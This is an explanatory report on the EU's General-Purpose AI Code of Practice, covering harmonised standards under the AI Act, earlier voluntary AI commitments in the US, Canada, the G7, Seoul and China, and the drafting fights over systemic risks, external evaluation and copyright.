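# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI as an Interim Rulebook Before Harmonised Standards

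## What harmonised standards do in EU law, and why general-purpose AI had none

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It describes how they can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, convened the independent experts who drafted the code, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025.

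The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, applied from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). No European technical standard for meeting them existed on that date, and the Code fills that gap. EU product-safety law leaves much of its technical detail to such standards. A company that follows an officially recognised one gains a legal advantage that no other document offers, so providers of general-purpose models could not get that advantage when their duties began.

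### How a harmonised standard comes about

Under the European approach to standards, legislators write down the outcome they want and technical experts work out the methods. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) gives an example from food safety, where experts can set a laboratory test and a limit in parts per million below which the risk of lead poisoning from a given food counts as acceptable. A food company can then run the test without having to decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

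A harmonised standard is a standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Three bodies can write them. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) took on the work for the AI Act. The two had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission specifies which parts of the law the standards should cover and when they are due. The Commission consults the standards bodies on a draft, and representatives of the member states' governments have to approve the final version. The standards bodies may refuse the request, but Pouget and colleagues note that they usually accept it, even when they doubt they can deliver on time.

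Experts from the national standards bodies then write the drafts in working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules bar them from disclosing the contents of working drafts. A text moves forward only when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach a consensus. Where possible, they build on the work of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, which keeps European standards in line with world trade rules. However, the European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and requested a new standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, attributes the mismatch to purpose: existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI,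 whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights.

The national standards bodies then vote and comment on the complete draft in a stage called the enquiry. Their comments often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" from that country later, or drop the disputed material. If the comments are very hostile, the group may have to rewrite large parts of the text and put it through a second enquiry. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, in which a "yes" may come with only minor edits and a "no" can trigger another round of drafting. After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale.

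At this point the text is a European standard but has no special force under the AI Act. The Commission still has to check it against the request and the Act. Commission officials already know the text because they observe JTC 21's meetings and comment on drafts, but they do not write it. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts an implementing act (a measure that puts an existing EU law into practice) citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex maps the legal requirements to the clauses of the standard.

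### What the presumption of conformity changes

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, it carries a presumption of conformity. Market surveillance authorities and courts presume that anyone who complies with the standard also complies with the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

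Suppose a cited standard specified how to test a model's ability to assist in a cyberattack. A provider that ran the tests as prescribed could rely on the standard, and a regulator who thought the result inadequate would have to show why the provider still fell short of the law. Without the standard, the provider would have to defend its choice of tests as well as its results.

An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption also holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements or obligations in question. When a working group drops contested material during the enquiry, companies must therefore prove compliance on the missing points themselves.

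Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company may instead rely on its own reading of the law, helped by legal opinions or an industry handbook. Such documents can appear sooner than a standard and fit a company's situation better, as Pouget and colleagues point out, but they give no presumption of conformity. A standard that contained only recommendations would not give one either. The Joint Research Centre states that a document must set requirements to be used for this purpose, so a text vague enough to satisfy every participant would not qualify.

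### Who has duties, and what they are

The AI Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A system is a product that someone uses, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component it runs on. Under the legal definition in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Its provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free.

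A company that builds its model into its own product and puts that product on the market has generally placed the model on the market too, even if it does not sell access to the model separately. The Commission's 2024 guidance makes an exception for models used purely for internal, non-essential processes without affecting anyone's rights, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

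Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers risks that significantly affect the EU market, through either a model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which recital 111 in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, regulators presume that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a unit of computation). A provider can contest that presumption by showing that its model lacks such capabilities. Farrell and Emborg (2025)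 cite an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above the threshold in August 2025.

The Commission supervises all these models through its AI Office. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises the Commission. National authorities, which supervise most AI systems, do not enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

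- **Article 53:**
  - keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request
  - give companies that build on the model the information they need, for example about its capabilities and limitations
  - have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
  - publish a summary of the content used for training
- **Article 55:**
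  - evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or cause harm)
  - assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
  - track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
  - protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to meet the first two duties under Article 53, unless their models pose systemic risk.

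The list is short, and the legal text behind it adds little detail. The evaluation duty in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not name any. It also does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, or what level of cybersecurity is adequate for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might be a target for theft. A harmonised standard would normally answer such questions, though perhaps less neatly than for lead in food. Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts can find comparable numerical thresholds even for high-risk AI systems, because the field is too diverse and lacks the decades of experience behind established products. They expect AI standards to prescribe processes that still depend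 on expert judgement.

### Three routes to compliance

The legislators knew that standards would take time, and in 2024 they wrote three ways to show compliance into the Act. Article 53(4) lists them for the general duties and Article 55(2) for the systemic-risk duties.

A provider may rely on a code of practice only "until a harmonised standard is published", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Once a European harmonised standard exists, complying with it gives the provider a presumption of conformity with the obligations it covers. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Farrell and Emborg think this last route may be slower and more burdensome, since the provider has to make its case for each obligation without an agreed text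 to point to.

So the Act gave codes of practice a temporary role from the outset. Unlike harmonised standards, codes grant no presumption of conformity, as confirmed in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. But recital 117 of the original Act, printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, describes codes as a "central tool" for compliance on which providers should be able to rely.

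The AI Act leaves some doubt about when a harmonised standard replaces a code. CEN and CENELEC publish a standard before the Commission has assessed and cited it, and under Article 40 the presumption of conformity depends on that citation. Read literally, Article 55(2) could end a provider's right to rely on a code before the new standard carries any presumption. Recital 117 suggests a more sensible reading, in which the standard takes over once it has been published and the AI Office has found it suitable for the obligations. No such standard is expected soon, so the question has had no practical effect.

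As a fallback, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set common rules through implementing acts if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Providers would then have faced detailed, binding rules without the role in drafting them that Article 56 offers for a code.

### A standardisation request for other products

JTC 21 was already at work when the Act became law, but on a different part of it. The Commission adopted its first request in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. It covers ten areas:

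- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

All of them concern high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Remote biometric identification is one example.

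The Joint Research Centre states that the request "excludes obligations for general-purpose AI models", although several of these headings would suit such models just as well. The work considers these models only as components of other systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on top of one, the standards should apply to that system, so their drafters have to consider current model technology. The standards do not cover how the model's own provider can meet Article 53 or 55.

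Timing explains only part of the omission. The 2023 request was based on the Commission's proposal, not the final Act. But the Commission updated the request in June 2025, almost a year after the final text became available, and according to Pouget and colleagues the scope stayed the same.

The Act allows standards for general-purpose models. Article 40 explicitly extends the presumption of conformity to these models and requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests for their obligations "as applicable", but the Commission had not issued one. Farrell and Emborg wrote in August 2025 that such a request was yet to be drafted and that its timing would depend largely on how well the Code worked. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

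An earlier request would not have produced standards in time. According to Farrell and Emborg, European standards often take up to three years, and longer for more technical subjects. Even if the Commission had sent a request on the day the Act entered into force, a three-year process would have ended in August 2027, two years after the duties began to apply.

### When the rules apply

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers that released new models from that date had to comply immediately. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

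For the first year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Farrell and Emborg describe that year as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the rules.

Standards for high-risk AI systems ran late, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for those systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with products already under EU safety law. Their reasons included the delays to standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The same amending regulation left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Providers of those models had the Code by then, but they still had no harmonised standard, and none was in preparation.

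## Voluntary codes outside the EU and the choice of codes for the AI Act, 2023 to mid-2024

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, the United States, Canada and the G7, a group of large advanced economies, published voluntary commitments for AI companies. The UK and South Korea added another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance followed in December 2024. Much of the content of these texts overlaps with the Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as testing for risks and protecting models against theft, but no law requires companies to keep the commitments. In November 2023, three EU governments proposed a similar approach for the AI Act, and the dispute over their proposal shaped the role that codes now have in the Act.

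### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments proposed by the Biden administration. The administration had consulted 20 other governments about them, including those of France, Germany and Italy, according to a copy of the fact sheet in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). That September the White House announced a second group of eight companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

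The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- test their models before major releases, with help from outside experts, for risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and self-replication
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights against theft and insider threats
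- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
- prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The commitments in the July text that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that these commitments did not cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

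The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies, and a company that broke its commitments faced no penalty. The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

### Whether the companies kept their promises

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company, giving a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team.

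The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

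Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best performers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two points out of three. The paper reports an average of 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. With eleven zeros and no full marks, the average cannot exceed 21%, so the lower figure is more plausible.

Sharing information with the government was also rare. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute access their models for risk assessments. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that do not make audio or image models received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged about 84%.

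A company could score zero and still have kept its commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not show how the companies would have behaved without the commitments. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how hard the commitments were to check than of how well the companies behaved.

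Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify the goal of each future commitment and the evidence that would show a company has met it, tailor commitments to a company's role in the supply chain, and make public verification possible. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements between their scorers.

### What became of the White House commitments

The companies intended the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", without specifying a country. The AI Act now covers several of the same issues, so a company could argue that its commitments have expired, at least in Europe.

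After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their voluntary AI commitments. According to its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce answered in general terms.

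By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic's July 2026 transparency page links its work on risk assessment, security and public reporting to the Hiroshima and Seoul commitments, but not to the 2023 commitments.

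Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Biden had issued to follow up the commitments, but he did not cancel the commitments. In September 2026 he signed a new voluntary accord with six companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 text, told Sanger (2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*) that the Biden administration had issued the order because it knew pledges alone would not be enough.

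### Canada's code

Canada launched its own code on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect, as the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) announced. The text, from the Government of Canada (2023), contains 18 measures under six headings:

- accountability
- safety
- fairness and equity
- transparency
- human oversight and monitoring
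- validity and robustness

Canada's code distinguishes between organisations that develop a generative AI system and those that manage its operation. It also includes more measures for systems available to the public. The developer of a public chatbot, for example, should arrange third-party audits before release, describe the types of data used for training, and offer a free way to detect the chatbot's output. None of these measures apply to a developer whose system is not public. The code largely avoids a problem that Wang and colleagues criticise in the White House commitments, which were the same for companies with very different businesses.

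The weakness of Canada's voluntary code is that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were not among its signatories in mid-2026. Six organisations joined 40 earlier signatories in March 2025, when the government also published a guide for managers of AI systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The 46 signatories listed in mid-2026 include Cohere, IBM, BlackBerry, Mastercard and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. The code does not change existing legal obligations, and it sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it.

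### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started during its G7 presidency that year. The code lists 11 actions in areas including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed up to it as they have to some national commitments, so at first it was difficult to tell who was following it.

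In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's use, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

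Participants answer a set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the reports. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge and to report at least every 12 months. Companies are describing themselves in these reports, but outsiders can compare the descriptions with the companies' behaviour, and the White House commitments had no equivalent.

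Participation has been modest. The OECD first published reports from 19 organisations, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now counts 25 in the first round. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework, designed to attract more small and medium-sized companies. The OECD will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

### The Seoul commitments

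The UK and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit, and the UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included the leading US developers, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, the US start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

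Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess the risks of its models and when it might not deploy one. The EU's Code would later require a similar document from providers of models with systemic risk. According to the UK government, the companies also committed "to not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". That commitment goes further than anything in the White House text. However, the companies write their own frameworks, so they have a large say in what counts as sufficient.

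Anthropic's safety policy shows how much discretion this leaves companies. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing training and deployment if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's safeguards. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reported that a rewritten version, published in February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic still lists the policy as one of the ways it meets the Seoul commitments. The new version may be compatible with them, but the commitments give no regulator the power to decide whether it is.

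Four major developers had agreed at the UK's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

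### China's industry commitments

The organisers of the Seoul commitments also approached Chinese companies before the summit, but few signed at first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. In December 2024 the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese think tank, announced a domestic set of commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

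AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises the signatories' promises: teams for safety and risk management, rigorous model testing, protection of data and infrastructure, more transparency, and safety research. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment also sees a strong similarity.

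The Chinese commitments are a form of industry self-regulation. In July 2025 DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly published accounts of how they had carried out the commitments. Like the OECD's reports, these accounts are limited because the companies describe their own conduct.

### The proposal to rely on codes in the EU

The EU could have taken the same path. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on how people use AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that added binding duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. That November, in the final weeks of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed such duties.

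Germany, France and Italy set out their position in a non-paper, an informal document that governments use to test support for an idea. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign, but the rules would bind those that did.

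Euractiv (2023) reported that no sanctions would have applied at first. The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation* reported that developers would have had to produce model cards, documents that describe a model.

The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. They also objected to writing untested norms into law and proposed codes for an interim period instead, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Industrial policy also played a part, as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral were developing their own foundation models and had pressed for lighter rules.

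Critics of the proposal immediately objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed a code, and that nothing would happen if they did not. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that dropping foundation models from the Act could make the law a historic failure.

The argument about applications also has a practical weakness. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model can test the chatbot, but it did not choose the model's training data and cannot secure the weights on the developer's servers. If the law regulated only applications, the small company would be responsible for problems that only the developer could fix.

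The record of the White House commitments, which Wang and colleagues published almost two years later, supports one of the critics' points, that outsiders struggle to find out whether companies keep promises nobody monitors. It does not show that binding rules work better, and Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence so far on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach.

### The compromise of December 2023

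In December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to impose binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models and to keep codes as an interim way to meet those duties.

France, Germany and Italy thus kept the codes they had proposed, and even their interim role. They lost on their paper's main point, that codes should replace statutory duties. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* describes the final result as "enforceable rules with penalties".

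The wording also changed, from "codes of conduct" in the non-paper to "codes of practice" in Article 56 of the Act, which deals with the codes for general-purpose models. The Act uses "codes of conduct" for voluntary standards of behaviour for AI systems that the high-risk rules do not cover.

A provider can refuse to sign a code of practice, just as a company could refuse to sign the White House commitments. A company that abandons its White House commitments has no remaining obligation on the points they covered, unless another law applies. A provider that does not sign the Code, or leaves it, however, still has its duties under Articles 53 and 55 and has to show in another way that it meets them.

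Eleven of the 16 White House signatories, for example, published no adequate evidence that they were protecting model weights, and no authority could use the commitments to demand it. Article 55 makes this protection a legal duty for providers of models with systemic risk, and the Commission can now demand information from them whether or not they have signed the Code.

Anthropic also separates its voluntary commitments from its legal compliance. Its scaling policy is voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice. In December 2025 it published a separate framework for complying with regulatory requirements, including SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. Anthropic can revise either document, but revising the compliance framework does not change what the law requires.

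The compromise did not make the duties more precise. Article 55's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity is as open-ended as the White House text's "appropriately secure environment", and the Code's drafters had to work out the details.

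## How the Code was drafted, July 2024 to July 2025

On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the AI Office invited companies, researchers and civil society groups to help draft the Code. The European Commission (2024) gave them until 25 August to apply and planned to finish by April 2025, about three months before the duties for general-purpose models began. Thirteen independent experts wrote three public drafts and a final version, which came out on 10 July 2025. This was almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and left providers about three weeks before their duties began.

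### Who could take part

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required participating companies to have operations in the EU or concrete plans for them. Civil society and rightsholder organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a group that the Code would affect. Academics and other independent experts could live anywhere but had to show relevant expertise.

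The AI Office also opened a public consultation in July, which drew 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400. Much of the difference may be because an organisation could send one person to each of the four working groups and academics took part as individuals.

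### Who held the pen

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. It looked for knowledge of the subject, the ability to manage a large consultation, and independence. Applicants had to declare their interests and could have none, financial or otherwise, that might affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid, which Farrell and Emborg attribute to the same concern for independence.

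| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Risk management and governance within companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

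Most of them came from universities and research institutes. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors.

Only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, but other participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing. Under the call, participants were to look for common ground, and the final Code was to reflect their submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework". The call did not provide for a vote, so in practice the drafters had to decide which comments to follow when participants disagreed.

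The AI Office gave the drafters legal advice and organised the meetings. It also had to assess the finished Code, together with the AI Board, so the drafters could not ignore its views.

Model providers could also influence the text through workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before the first draft existed. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission justified this access by calling providers the main addressees of the Code under Article 56. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the plenary.

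### Three drafts in four months

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, contained 22 measures, many of them only in outline. The chairs wrote that they had too little time for detailed proposals. They added open questions throughout the text, such as what should count as a serious incident. Participants had two weeks to respond, and the drafters received 354 submissions.

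The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for comments on the first. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reorganised the text into 21 commitments, with more specific measures under them. The chairs warned participants not to read too much into unchanged passages, which they might not have got to yet. Comments were due by 15 January, so the consultation ran over Christmas and New Year.

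The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code has 12 commitments in total. The drafters also merged provisions, so the lower number does not by itself show that the duties became lighter. For example, the three copyright measures in the first draft became one commitment in the second.

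The delays began with the third draft. Farrell and Emborg describe it as two weeks late, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it was nearly a month late and that the AI Office gave no explanation. The drafters then worked on the final version for more than three months without publishing another draft. They presented it at a closing plenary on 3 July, and the Commission published it a week later.

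### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

Providers have to test for and reduce the risks that the Code treats as systemic, so companies and civil society groups argued over what belonged on the list. The first draft named six risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
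- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Providers could add other risks, including mass privacy violations and further harms to fundamental rights, but did not have to. Discrimination was therefore the main fundamental rights risk that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have had to examine.

In the second draft, the chairs separated these systemic risks from a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) counts discrimination among the risks that became optional in this draft. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the change to the third draft. Its account is more convincing because it had seen lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale,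 illegal discrimination" to become optional, and they would have had no reason to ask if it already was.

Under the third draft, a provider had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The legal argument for this condition is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, and a much weaker model can also rank job applicants unfairly. But the Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and a single biased model could affect applicants at thousands of companies that use it in their recruitment software.

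Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. In March 2025 a group of current and former members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), the MEPs accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed". Torchio and Goodger raise a similar legal objection, that ranking the risks contradicted the Act's definition.

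The third draft included the change that Google and Microsoft had requested, but the chairs could have reached the same view independently from the Act's definition.

The final text requires signatories to analyse systematically whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcome this but want the AI Office to add discrimination to the list in a future revision.

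### External evaluation of models

The rules on external evaluation changed less. Under the first draft, a provider would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of a model with systemic risk, for instance by the AI Office or a suitable outside evaluator. After release, the provider would also allow meaningful independent testing, for example by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against legitimate research.

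The chairs were unsure how strict to be about outside testing before release. They asked when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who would qualify as an evaluator. They also asked participants how the Code could account for the evaluation industry's immaturity. Providers would struggle to follow a rule requiring external evaluation of every model if there were few competent evaluators to hire.

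The second draft kept external risk assessment as a separate commitment. An employee of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies resisted the requirement. It remained in the final Code, which requires an external evaluation of new models with systemic risk unless they are "similarly safe" to models that already comply.

That exception was only partly a late concession. In the first draft, the chairs had already written that extensive measures were less necessary if a new model had the same high-impact capabilities as models that companies had deployed safely. Torchio and Goodger think external evaluation may become normal despite the exception, because companies want their new models to differ from the old ones.

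### Copyright

The same non-profit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholders have not opted out. The drafters had to decide how much a provider should do to check whether its training data met these conditions.

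The first draft contained several duties:

- carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before agreeing to use another company's dataset
- ensure lawful access to protected works
- use only web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which website owners can specify what crawlers may not collect
- take reasonable measures to keep crawlers away from piracy websites
- keep records of data sources and permissions, and give them to the AI Office on request

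The measure on lawful access was among the most contested in the second draft. Criticism also came from outside the technology industry. Communia (2025), commenting from a users' rights perspective, saw a few improvements in the copyright section but considered the scope of some measures "unduly broad".

Google and Microsoft argued that the measures would reverse the burden of proof by making companies demonstrate their own compliance. In a copyright dispute, the rightsholder normally has to prove infringement. Rightsholders replied that they often cannot find out whether a company has trained a model on their work. Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, said that without a list of titles, rightsholders could neither complain nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs.

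The third draft was closer to the companies' position. The drafters replaced due diligence on another company's dataset with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about it, and a ban on infringing uses of the model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. They also weakened the commitment to publish information about compliance with opt-outs. The European Commission described the section as containing the core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form", but this description omits that some of them were weaker.

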